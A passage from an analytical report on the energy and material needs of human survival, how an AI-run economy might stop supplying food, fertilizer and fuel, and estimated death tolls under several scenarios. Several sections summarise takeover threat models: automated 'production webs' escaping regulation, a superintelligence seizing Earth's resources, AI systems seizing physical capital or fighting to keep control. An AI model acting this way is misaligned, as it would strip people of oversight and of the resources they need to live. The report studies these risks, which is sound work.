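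Many of the plants that supply essential goods can't cut their output to the level that survival requires. The world has roughly 30 million tractors. If each contains 4 tonnes of steel and lasts 20 years, replacing them takes 6 Mt of steel a year, about 0.3% of world output. Making that steel would use around 0.1 EJ of energy. But blast furnaces, chip factories and oil refineries can't run at 0.3% of their capacity. A smaller economy would have to keep a few of these plants running near full output and close the rest. That would take planning and leave the economy vulnerable if one of the remaining plants failed.

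*Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards* (Vélez-Henao and Pauliuk, 2023) estimates that a decent life requires 32 tonnes of materials per person in direct use, nearly all of it in buildings, and another 11 tonnes in the industries that supply people. For 8.3 billion people, those industries would need about 90 billion tonnes. Survival would require less, but nobody seems to have estimated how much less.

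Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to making ammonia more sustainably. The IEA's more sustainable scenario needs about $14 billion of investment a year, roughly the same as current trends. By comparison, the largest technology companies made capital investments of more than $400 billion in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

### Comparing data centres with ammonia in the same units

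Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. In November 2026, the IEA projected that they would use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 if governments follow their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The IEA's previous projection was 950 TWh.

The 485 TWh of electricity that data centres use equals 1.7 EJ, about a fifth of the energy that ammonia plants use. This comparison understates data centres' energy use because power stations lose much of their fuel's energy as heat, while ammonia plants mostly use raw fuel. One fairer comparison counts the gas needed to generate the data centres' electricity, assuming that power stations are 50% efficient. Another counts the electricity that would be needed to make the ammonia from water and air.

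Rosa and Gabrielli, writing in Rural 21, estimate that electricity at 1,200 TWh. Making a tonne of ammonia this way usually takes 9 or 10 MWh, so 1,200 TWh would make about 130 Mt. The estimate therefore appears to cover only the ammonia used for fertilizer. The last row of the table scales it up.

| Use | As electricity (TWh) | As fuel (EJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 485 | 3.5 |
| Data centres, 2030 (projected) | 1,000 | 7.2 |
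| Ammonia for fertilizer | 1,200 | 6.0 |
| All ammonia | About 1,700 | 8.6 |

On either measure, data centres now use about half as much energy as ammonia production for fertilizer, and they should roughly match it by 2030. The data-centre figures exclude the energy used to make their chips and construct their buildings.

The electric route would use less energy in total than the present one, 4.3 EJ instead of 6 EJ. Rosa and Gabrielli also write that it would take 25 times more energy, but they compare its 1,200 TWh with only the 48 TWh of electricity that ammonia production uses now, leaving out the gas and coal.

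Data centres and ammonia plants compete for natural gas. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030. Generating 100 TWh from gas burns about 20 billion cubic metres, while the world's ammonia plants use 170 billion a year. Growth on this scale could raise the price of fertilizer in some places, but it would not leave the world short of gas for ammonia. Even 1,000 TWh would be only 3% of the 33,600 TWh of global electricity demand that the IEA forecasts for 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

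### How fast a growing sector could use all the energy

A small share can become a large one quickly if it keeps doubling. If world energy use stays constant, the time a sector takes to use all of it is:

years = doubling time × log₂(100 / present share in %)

A sector that uses 1% of the world's energy would have to double its energy use 6.6 times to use all of it. If it doubled every year, that would take under seven years. The second and third rows of the table use the growth rates the IEA reports for 2025, which are 50% for data centres focused on AI and 17% for all data centres.

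| Doubling time | Yearly growth | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 50% to 100% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 5.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| 1.7 years | 50% | 9.7 | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| 4.4 years | 17% | 24.9 | 4.4 | 29.3 |
| 10 years | 7% | 56 | 10 | 66 |

Growth in world supply delays the result only slightly. If supply keeps rising by 1.7% a year, as it did in 2025, the first total becomes 6.8 years and the third becomes 33 years.

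These calculations are not forecasts. Data centres use 0.4% of final energy, and the IEA's projection for 2030 implies that their use will double in a little under five years. At that pace they would need almost four decades to reach 100%. Shortages of memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are already slowing their growth. Electricity makes up only 21% of final energy, according to NEI Magazine, so data centres would need many new power stations before they could use much more than a fifth of the total.

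If a sector got past those limits, people would have little time to react. When it used half of the world's energy, the other half would still cover the 37.5 EJ survival budget almost six times over, if whoever controlled that energy, human or AI, left it for people to use. If the sector's energy use doubled every year, it would start cutting into that budget about ten months later.

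## How an AI-run economy could stop supplying human needs

People could lose fertilizer, fuel and medicines without any AI system trying to harm them. Machines might outbid them for energy and land. Governments might neglect people whose work and taxes they no longer needed. Automated companies that traded mainly with each other might use up farmland and water, or a single very capable AI system might take whatever it could use. None of this would happen if people still controlled both AI systems and the economy, and wanted to keep each other alive, because survival would take less than a tenth of the energy people use now.

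### What would have to happen first

An economy could stop supplying human needs only if it could run without people. At present, data centres would soon stop working if the miners, electricians and chip engineers they depend on went hungry. Robots would have to take over nearly all of this work, including repairing other robots. AI systems, or companies run by them, would also need control of money, factories and power stations that people could not take back.

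People might voluntarily give up control to AI. The 2026 paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all the work people do) argues that automating a task gets cheaper as computing improves, but checking the result takes human time, which stays scarce. A company can therefore gain by letting its AI systems act unchecked. The paper predicts that if many companies do this, the result will be a "Hollow Economy" with enormous output and shrinking human control.

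People could go hungry even if humans kept full control of the machines, because a few people who owned them all could outbid everyone else for food. A government could then tax the owners and feed the rest, but only while the owners or the government could still direct the machines.

### How machines could outbid people for food

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), the economists Korinek and Stiglitz treat people and AI systems as two populations that need resources to survive and multiply. In their scenario, AI systems keep getting better at producing goods and at using energy and materials to make more AI systems, while human biology hardly changes. At first people benefit from cheap goods, and AI systems mostly compete for materials such as silicon. As AI systems multiply, they bid up the prices of land and energy until most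 people can't afford them.

*Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models human and AI populations whose growth rates depend on the resources each member gets. If AI systems can still multiply at an energy price that makes human numbers shrink, the price keeps rising. The human population could decline without famine. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people might have too few children because they couldn't afford to raise them.

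In an economy with two goods, food and machine work, wages could fall below the price of food. Suppose a hectare of land can feed five people. The same hectare covered with solar panels supplies about 100 kilowatts on average, enough to run 100 machines that each do one person's job. Employers won't pay a worker more than a machine costs, and farmers have to match the rent that machine owners offer for land. Farming costs other than rent are $200 per person fed.

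highest yearly wage = machine cost + land rent / 100

price of a year's food = $200 + land rent / 5

| Stage | Machine cost per year, without land | Land rent per hectare | Highest wage | Food for one person | Years of food that a year's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | $20,000 | $500 | $20,005 | $300 | 67 |
| Middle | $2,000 | $5,000 | $2,050 | $1,200 | 1.7 |
| Late | $500 | $50,000 | $1,000 | $10,200 | 0.1 |

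In the late stage, a year's wages buy about five weeks of food. A rise in land rent adds 20 times as much to the price of food as to the wage, because a hectare supports 100 machines but feeds only five people. Rice prices rose faster than wages in much the same way in Bengal in 1943.

Other inputs would probably run short before farmland. Solar panels on all 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would supply about 4,700 EJ a year, more than ten times present final energy use, and AI companies would have good reason to use deserts first. Gas and electricity could become too expensive much sooner, as gas did for European ammonia plants in 2022.

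Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the general argument with a standard formula:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, which is fixed. The wage is the output that one more worker adds, and AI systems that can replace people count as labour. If the exponents on labour, capital and land were, for example, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a thousandfold increase in labour alone would cut wages by 94%. If capital also grew a thousandfold, wages would halve, and doubling A would return them to their original level.

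An early collapse in wages therefore requires AI workers to multiply much faster than factories, power lines and technology improve. Barnett expects technology to approach physical limits later, while the number of AI workers keeps growing. He guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100.

### Whether comparative advantage would protect people

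Some economists reply that people would always have work because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes all the buns and trades half of them for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

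*AGI will not make labor worthless* applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that people and AI systems are far from perfect substitutes, so people can specialise, trade and become more productive as the number of AI workers grows.

Ricardo's result shows only that Sylvania does better with trade than without it. Its people could still have too little to eat in both cases. The result also assumes that both sides survive and keep what they own. Yudkowsky points out that an AI system able to take people's land might gain more from doing so than from buying their products. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model in which the most powerful AI agents bring no economic benefit to people or weaker agents in any equilibrium. People might then gain nothing from trade, though they wouldn't necessarily lose what they already had.

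*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. In the model, once AI can do everything, a worker earns the value of the computing needed to replace them. Average wages stay above their pre-AGI level, even though labour's share of income falls towards zero. But the model assumes that computing can grow without limit and doesn't include a fixed supply of land. It also has only one final product, so it can't show food becoming expensive while everything else gets cheaper.

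Working horses are the usual example of workers who could no longer earn their keep. A paper from the Hoover Institution describes how technology first increased the number of horses and later made it collapse. The United States had 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a plough, but a farmer with a tractor had little reason to buy hay for it. Being able to do useful work therefore doesn't guarantee survival. But unlike people, horses never owned land or voted, and their owners decided how many to breed.

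### Living on investments or public money

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much richer even if wages collapse, because people also earn money from investments.

Returns on wealth would help only people who own enough. The poorest half of humanity holds about 2% of the world's wealth, very roughly $2,000 per person, and much of it is in homes and animals. A 5% return on $2,000 would bring in $100 a year. Returns might be much higher in an automated economy, but food prices might be too.

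Automated companies might also stop needing ordinary people's savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how falling wages make workers' savings a less valuable source of finance. If using these savings always has a net cost above some minimum, companies stop relying on them altogether within a finite time. If the cost shrinks as companies use less of this money, their reliance on it may decline without ever reaching zero.

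Korinek and Stiglitz suggest taxing land and other resources in fixed supply. Such a tax wouldn't reduce their supply, and their owners' huge gains could pay for everyone else's needs. Governments could instead forbid people to sell their land and energy rights, creating what Korinek and Stiglitz call a human "reservation". In the late stage of the example above, a person with a fifth of a hectare could eat what they grew there, however high rents rose. Without such a ban, an offer of $10,000 a year in rent would tempt someone who could earn at most $1,000.

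Another proposal is to design the economy so that it always serves consumers. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) recommends steering production towards greater consumption, with each good weighted by its price. People without money buy nothing, so this system could work as designed while they starved. It would need to be combined with a guaranteed income.

These remedies all depend on AI systems respecting property and law, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge in a footnote. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that conflict over energy, land or minerals could lead capable AI systems to seize all physical capital and reduce human incomes to zero. Its analysis of taxes and payments therefore covers only futures without a takeover.

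### Governments that no longer need their citizens

A government could keep everyone fed even if few people had jobs or savings. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments might lose their reasons for doing so. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states depend on human work. Labour has received about 60% of US income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has pushed them to provide schools and political rights. That pressure would weaken if AI systems did the work and the fighting, and taxes on AI profits funded the state.

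Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but steadily lose influence over a fast-growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, even though entertainment could still be almost free. AI systems might outbid people for resources, or the supply chains that serve people might decay because people account for so little spending. A fertilizer plant, for instance, might close because a power station supplying data centres would pay more for its gas.

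The political and economic changes would reinforce each other. Companies would have more money to influence politicians, and governments that restricted AI would risk falling behind others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this scenario into a flowchart that ends with people unable to afford basic necessities. It concludes that much of the effort to reduce the risk must go into managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

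Oil states give some idea of what governments do when they don't depend on taxing their citizens' work. Kuwait has used its oil money to provide generous public services, while most people in Equatorial Guinea have remained poor. A government that doesn't need taxpayers can neglect its citizens more easily, but it won't necessarily do so. The comparison with an AI-run economy is imperfect, because the rulers of oil states are human and still depend on human police and soldiers.

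*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Millions of people who lost their incomes would probably protest or vote for limits, which could interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could help governments influence public opinion and make it harder for people to organise. Even so, distributing food is much easier than stopping AI and would cost a rich economy little. Mass starvation seems unlikely while people still control the state's budget and security forces.

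### Automated companies that trade with each other

Governments could lose that control without a coup. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how competition might bring this about:

1. Companies buy AI software that automates most of their managers' work, and rivals that don't buy it fall behind.
2. Automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade with each other and with robotic factories. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from other companies.
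3. Within a few years, most of these companies replace all their human workers and give them generous retirement packages.
4. Goods become very cheap, so courts find no harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer follow what they do.
5. People eventually realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
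6. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Land and water would become a problem long before oxygen. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up less than 1% of the oxygen in the air.

Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The versions all end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates most, so making a single company or AI system safe would not be enough.

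The last two steps are the least convincing. Competition explains why companies automate, but not why they would stop selling to people who could still pay. Governments would also have years to protect farmland and water while goods were still plentiful. Critch answers that governments couldn't shut the companies down without a civil war against both the companies and the people who relied on them. Regulating water use should be easier than shutting down whole industries, at least until the companies could ignore the law.

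### A superintelligence that takes the resources

A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost everything, might not need markets. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that such a system would probably destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing other goals, because more energy and material would help with almost any goal. The book's online supplement adds that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep them.

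The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book barely argues for one of its main assumptions, that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. Yudkowsky's essay offers some support for this. He writes that AI companies reward systems for solving hard problems persistently, so an easy-going system would lose out to a more profitable one.

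Yudkowsky disputes the view that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has far more energy. An AI system that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would still have to give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's light to leave Earth in daylight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, which Arnault could easily afford but wouldn't pay without a reason.

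Earth could become uninhabitable much earlier, because nearly all the energy that machines use turns into heat. World energy supply is now about 19 terawatts. Six doublings would raise it to about 1,200 terawatts, or 2.4 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by roughly 2°C. After ten doublings, the heating would be about ten times that caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Nuclear power and sunlight collected in space would both have this effect. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway.

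### Whether slight concern would be enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out the main counterargument in a reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He estimates that an AI system would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by letting humanity die. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. A trillionth of the whole world's resources is $100 a year, and people already spend more than that on many things they care about only slightly. An AI system might care that much about the civilisation that created it.

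Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, estimates that if AI systems had already seized nearly all power, there would be about a 25% chance that their industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they might care about people or expect others, such as aliens they met later, to reward them for it. He puts the chance that such a motive would fail at about 15%, after allowing for the possibility that it is strong. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72% chance that people would survive the expansion. He raises this to about 75% because AI systems might not want to expand quickly.

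A small motive to keep humans alive could fail if the AI systems were impatient, or if several were racing each other and couldn't agree to slow down. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for human extinction after a takeover. A system with no rivals would lose little by waiting a few days, but one competing with others could lose much of what it hoped to win.

Soares replies that making an AI system care even slightly about people in the right way is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. A system with a distorted version of that concern might replace people with something it liked better. He acknowledges that his essay covers only completely indifferent systems, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely complete indifference is. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human writing could give AI systems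 some regard for people, just as people probably wouldn't want to wipe out a civilisation of intelligent octopuses.

A related objection is that an AI system might have other weak preferences about Earth that could outweigh a weak preference for sparing people. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring* replies that many motives aren't only about how best to arrange matter. Few people would kill everyone on a planet to gain another galaxy, even if they valued the galaxy highly.

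Christiano's and Greenblatt's tiny fractions are shares of everything AI systems could eventually reach in space. People need a much larger share while the economy remains on Earth. The survival budget would still take 0.008% of final energy use after that use had doubled ten times, and cropland covers more than a tenth of the world's ice-free land. Yudkowsky notes that 800 gigawatts would be enough to power everyone's bodies, but people need that energy as food, and the cropland that grows it receives over 3,000 times that much power as sunlight. AI systems' slight concern for people would therefore protect them least during an early race for resources on Earth and much more once AI systems could expand into space.

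### What people would have left

The number of deaths would depend on how quickly people lost their inputs and whether they could still farm. The table gives rough judgements for each route if nobody stopped it.

| Route | Speed | Inputs lost | Whether people could still farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outbid people | Probably decades, but a few years if AI energy use doubled every year | Partial at first, with the poorest losing most | Landowners could, unless they sold |
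| Governments neglect their citizens | Years to decades | Differs between countries | Yes, while the state protected their property |
| Automated companies use up resources | A few years to replace workers, then probably decades | Little at first, nearly everything in the end | Until the companies took or ruined the land and water |
| A superintelligence takes resources | Months to years | Everything, unless it chose to spare people | No |

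The earlier estimate that 7.4 billion people could live without synthetic nitrogen assumes that farmers prepare, and a slow decline would give them time to do so. It also assumes that farmers keep their land, as does the central estimate that the harvest without any industrial inputs would be about 40% of today's. If AI systems also took half of the farmland still in use, the harvest would be about 20% of today's.

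*John Clark Levin's Shortform* argues that people would fight back against such losses, so industrial expansion is unlikely to kill them as a side effect unless they lose all power almost at once. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If AI systems fought to keep control, many deaths would be deliberate, and estimates based only on lost inputs would not include them.

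Even where farmers kept their land, city dwellers would still have to pay for food with wages, savings or help from the state.

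## Adding up the deaths under different scenarios

If every industrial input stopped within weeks, about 4 billion people, or half of humanity, would probably die within three years. Losing only synthetic nitrogen might kill half a billion over ten years, though good planning could prevent nearly all of those deaths. The table gives totals for a population of 8.3 billion.

| Case | Period | Central estimate | Range | Assumption that matters most |
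|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only synthetic nitrogen stops | 10 years | 0.5 billion | Almost none to 2.5 billion | How much animal feed people eat themselves |
| All industrial inputs stop within weeks | 3 years | 4.1 billion | 2.6–5.5 billion | How much food reaches people |
| Rising prices cut people off gradually | 20 years | 0.25 billion | 25 million to 0.9 billion | How deadly it is to be priced out |
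| People keep a tenth of today's energy | 10 years | 0.4 billion | 5 million to 4 billion | Whether the remaining factories can supply each other |

The ranges come from changing one assumption at a time. If several assumptions were wrong in the same direction, the true figure could fall outside these ranges.

### How to calculate a total

An estimate takes four steps:

1. Fix the scenario, including which inputs stop, how fast and for how long.
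2. Estimate the excess deaths from each cause over the same period. About 62 million people die every year anyway, and the total should leave them out.
3. Remove people counted under more than one cause.
4. Change each uncertain assumption in turn and state the resulting range.

The third step is the hardest. If hunger kills a share *a* of people and disease kills a share *b*, the standard formula for the combined share is:

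share who die = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

This formula is correct only if the two risks are independent. Suppose a town of 100 people has enough food for 40, and cholera would kill 10% of its people. Adding the two tolls gives 70 deaths, and the formula gives 64. But if cholera strikes first, it kills 10 people, and the food still feeds 40 of the remaining 90. The other 50 starve, and the total is 60. If cholera strikes after the famine and hunger has doubled its death rate, it kills 8 of the 40 survivors, and the total is 68.

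The failures that cause these deaths aren't independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that electricity, transport, health care and logistics depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others, though spare capacity and emergency plans can contain it.

### If synthetic nitrogen alone stops

The first two cases use the same pair of formulas for hunger, which combine the earlier ones for animal feed and for sharing:

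food per person = 2,900 kcal × harvest compared with today × (1 + 0.7 × share of feed crops people eat) × share of food that reaches them

share who die = 1 − food per person / food used per survivor

If there is more food per person than each survivor uses, the formula gives no deaths.

| Assumption | Only nitrogen stops | All inputs stop |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest compared with today | 60% | 40% |
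| Share of feed crops that people eat | 50% | 50% |
| Share of food that reaches people | 100% | 75% |
| Food per person (kcal a day) | 2,350 | 1,170 |
| Food used per survivor (kcal a day) | 2,500 | 2,300 |
| Share who die of hunger | 6% | 49% |
| Deaths from hunger | 0.5 billion | 4.1 billion |

A 60% harvest would feed 5.0 billion people on today's average diet if the same share of crops still went to animals. This is close to the earlier figure of 4.8 billion, which assumed people had time to plant more legumes and recycle more waste.

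Few of the deaths need happen in the first year. Losing a third of the cereal harvest would remove about 1,000 Mt of grain, and the world has about 960 Mt in stock. Governments would be unlikely to release all of this stock, but even half would give farmers and traders some time to adjust.

The next table shows how the hunger toll changes with each assumption.

| Assumption changed | Deaths if only nitrogen stops | Deaths if all inputs stop |
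|---|---|---|
| Harvest 10 percentage points higher or lower | None to 1.8 billion | 3.0–5.1 billion |
| People eat all or none of the feed crops | None to 2.5 billion | 3.0–5.2 billion |
| Share of food that reaches people (75–100% in the first case, 50–100% in the second) | 0.5–2.5 billion | 2.6–5.5 billion |
| Survivors use 2,100 or 2,900 kcal a day | None to 1.6 billion | 3.7–4.9 billion |

If only nitrogen fertilizer stops, trucks, ports and governments still work, so the death toll depends mostly on how animal feed is used. An estimate of no deaths is still too optimistic, because an average supply above 2,500 kcal doesn't guarantee that the poorest people can afford enough food. Many people go hungry today, when the average is 2,900 kcal.

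### If all industrial inputs stop within weeks

The 40% harvest is the central estimate given earlier for the years after stocks run out. Survivors use 2,300 kcal a day instead of the 2,100 in relief rations because many would be farming by hand. The 75% share of food that reaches people is a guess, and it has the largest effect on the total.

Deaths from losing water and medicine add little to the hunger toll. If 2% of the 4 billion city dwellers with piped water died, that would be 80 million deaths. This rate is four times the earlier central figure because the pumps have stopped too. Losing medicines and electricity would kill about 60 million people in three years, a figure interpolated between the earlier totals for one year and ten. About half of these 140 million people would otherwise have starved. The other 70 million raise the hunger toll by less than 2%, too little to change the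 rounded total.

If farms had enough diesel for the first harvest, most deaths would come in the second and third years. Otherwise, the worst hunger could begin within months.

### If rising prices cut people off over twenty years

In this case, machines gradually outbid people for land and energy. Suppose the share of people who can't afford basic needs rises steadily from zero to 30% in twenty years, and being priced out adds 1% a year to a person's risk of dying. An average of 1.25 billion people would be priced out over the period:

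1.25 billion × 20 years × 1% = 250 million excess deaths

Poorer people might also have fewer children. If births fell steadily from 130 million a year to 65 million, there would be 650 million fewer births over the period.

| Change over 20 years | Billions of people |
|---|---|
| Population today | 8.3 |
| Growth expected without the crisis | +1.2 |
| Births that don't happen | −0.65 |
| Excess deaths | −0.25 |
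| Population after 20 years | 8.6 |

The population ends up 0.9 billion smaller than expected. Excess deaths account for 250 million of that difference, and the rest comes from births that didn't happen. A census would still show population growth.

The death toll depends most on the extra risk of dying. At 0.1% a year, similar to the rise in Cuba in the 1990s, 25 million people would die. At 5%, about 0.9 billion would die, after excluding those already dead from each year's at-risk population. Changing the share priced out from 30% to 10% or 60% gives a narrower range of 80–500 million deaths. These figures cover only the first twenty years, and many more people could die later if prices kept rising.

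### If people keep a tenth of today's energy

A tenth of present final energy use is 44 EJ a year. The survival budget was 37.5 EJ, or 75 EJ if replacing worn-out equipment takes as much energy as running it. The 75 EJ falls to 41 EJ without cooking and heating, so people could keep farms, food transport, waterworks and hospitals running if they cooked and heated with wood. By the earlier estimate, 0.5–2.7 million people would die each winter without heating, or 5–27 million in ten years.

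That result requires careful allocation of energy and industrial goods. If a tenth of humanity got none and died at the 49% rate of the second case, about 0.4 billion people would die. If half of humanity got none, 2 billion would die.

The death toll would depend even more on which factories people kept than on how they shared the output. A random tenth of the world's factories would probably include ammonia plants with no catalyst supplier and tractor factories with no tyre supplier. Once spare parts ran out, deaths could approach the 4 billion of the second case.

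### Comparing the result with 1900

About 1.65 billion people were alive in 1900, before the Haber-Bosch process. If losing industry returned the population to that level, 6.65 billion people, or 80%, would die. The second case leaves 4.2 billion survivors, about two and a half times as many as lived in 1900.

The world could support more people without industry now than it had in 1900, for several reasons:

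- There is about 75% more cropland, which would support 2.9 billion people at the 1900 density of 1.9 per hectare.
- Crop varieties are better, though the advantage is smaller without fertilizer.
- People know how diseases spread. Washing hands, boiling water and drinking water with the right amounts of sugar and salt can save many lives without a factory.
- The 1900 population was still growing, so it wasn't the most that the farming of the time could support.

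There are also reasons to expect fewer survivors. In 1900, most people lived near farms, and farmers had working animals, suitable tools and the skill to use them. The world also had some industry, including railways, steamships and coal. Today's survivors would have to rebuild the older system while hungry, and they might eat their seed grain and oxen first. Fighting over food could destroy crops and keep farmers from their fields.

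Supporting 4.2 billion people on 1.5 billion hectares means feeding 2.8 people per hectare. That is about half the 5.5 that Chinese farms fed in the early twentieth century, but Chinese farmers had built up their soils and skills over centuries. If survivors worked three-quarters of today's cropland and fed only as many people per hectare as the world did in 1900, the land would support 2.1 billion people and 6.2 billion would die. This suggests that the estimate of 4.1 billion deaths is more likely too low than too high.

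### The claim that 90% of Americans would die

The best-known published estimate is that up to 90% of Americans would die within a year of losing the electric grid. It comes from debates about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth that can damage electronics and power lines over a wide area. In 2001, Congress set up a commission to study the threat.

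The 90% figure is often traced to a hearing on 10 July 2008, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described a then-unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which 90% of Americans are dead a year after an EMP attack, and asked the EMP commission's chairman, the physicist William Graham, whether this was realistic. Graham said it was "in the correct range". He acknowledged that nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million people, but thought about 30 million could survive in a mainly rural economy.

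*Millions of Americans Could Die* (2019), an article in The National Interest by Graham and two colleagues, collects testimony from before the hearing. In 2004, commission member Lowell Wood told Bartlett that the population would shrink until the technology of a century earlier could support it. Bartlett suggested it would fall by two-thirds. The article also quotes Wood giving the 90% figure to a Senate subcommittee in 2005.

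Later witnesses repeated the number with less explanation. In *Electromagnetic Pulse*, Pry (2014) told a House subcommittee that such an event could kill nine in ten Americans. *The EMP Threat* (Pry, 2015) changed this to "up to" nine in ten. According to Friedemann, the engineer George Baker told another hearing in 2015 that at least half of Americans would die within a year.

In July 2015, the former CIA director James Woolsey testified that there were two estimates of the share of the population that would die, two-thirds and 90%, and that the commission's 2008 report dealt briefly with the subject (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Protecting the Electric Grid from the Potential Threats of Solar Storms*, 2016). But the passage from the commission's report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and High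 Power Microwave (HPM) Devices* says only that "many people may ultimately die". Lead Stories (2023) quotes a private task force's report that describes the 90% as the commission's own estimate.

In their 2019 paper *An assessment of threats to the American power grid*, Weiss and Weiss reviewed the testimony, official reports and scientific papers. They found no published model behind the 90% figure and could not trace it to a primary source. They also wrote that the commission's chairman had given no estimate of deaths, but they overlooked his answer to Bartlett.

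The only calculation behind the 90% claim seems to be a comparison with past populations, and even that doesn't support it. Graham and his colleagues note that the United States had 50 million people in 1882 and 110 million in 1922, which are 85% and two-thirds below today's 330 million. Wood testified that the late nineteenth-century population was almost ten times smaller than in 2004, but it was only about five times smaller. The population was a tenth of its 2004 size around 1860, when the country had 30 million people.

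Past population is also a poor measure of how many people American land can feed. In the 1880s, settlers were still ploughing new land and the country exported grain. Americans now eat only 17% of their crop calories directly, so a harvest 80% smaller would still contain slightly more calories than they eat that way. But American farms depend heavily on machines, and without them the harvest could fall by more than 80%.

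The stronger argument for a very high death toll is that transport could fail. The EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) reports that supermarkets typically hold one to three days of food and says distribution may be the weakest part of the food supply. Under the hunger formula, 90% of people would die if only a tenth of the food the population needed was delivered. That could happen if nearly all trucks stopped for a year and neither the government nor other countries could restore deliveries.

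A year-long nationwide blackout would also be extreme. Weiss and Weiss cite a study for the insurer Lloyd's that estimated a severe solar storm would put 20–40 million Americans at risk of outages lasting up to one or two years. In that case, most of the country could send help. The 90% figure is a guess about the worst case and shouldn't serve as a central estimate even for a nationwide blackout.

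### Why mass death is different from extinction

Losing industrial inputs alone is very unlikely to kill everyone, because hunger eases as the population falls. Each survivor would have more land, tools and animals, and people can farm by hand without factories. If 99% of humanity died, 83 million people would still be alive. If people could farm only 1% of today's cropland, and each hectare fed as many people as in 1900, that land would support 28 million.

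Extinction would require something that kept harming the survivors after industry was gone. Machines could take all the farmland or heat the planet until crops failed. An AI system could hunt people down, or pollution could poison the soil and water everywhere. A long loss of sunlight would also remove the survivors' food supply.

Losing both farming and industry is far more dangerous than losing either one, because people could make some food without farming, but only with much of that industry. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers growing edible microbes on natural gas. Feeding one person this way takes roughly 800 kWh of electricity a year, about 6% of what the United States produces per person. Feeding 8.3 billion people would take about a fifth of the world's electricity. Small groups of survivors would struggle to do this, because they would have to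 keep power plants fueled and replace equipment that is hard to make without modern supply chains.

A collapse that left a few million people alive could still lead to extinction later, through disease, war or a run of failed harvests. The risk would be greatest if the survivors lived in small, isolated groups.

### Common errors in estimates

- Treating diets as deaths. Synthetic nitrogen provides about 4 billion diets, but the central estimate for losing it is 0.5 billion deaths.
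- Counting people who are never born. In the twenty-year case, this more than triples the apparent death toll.
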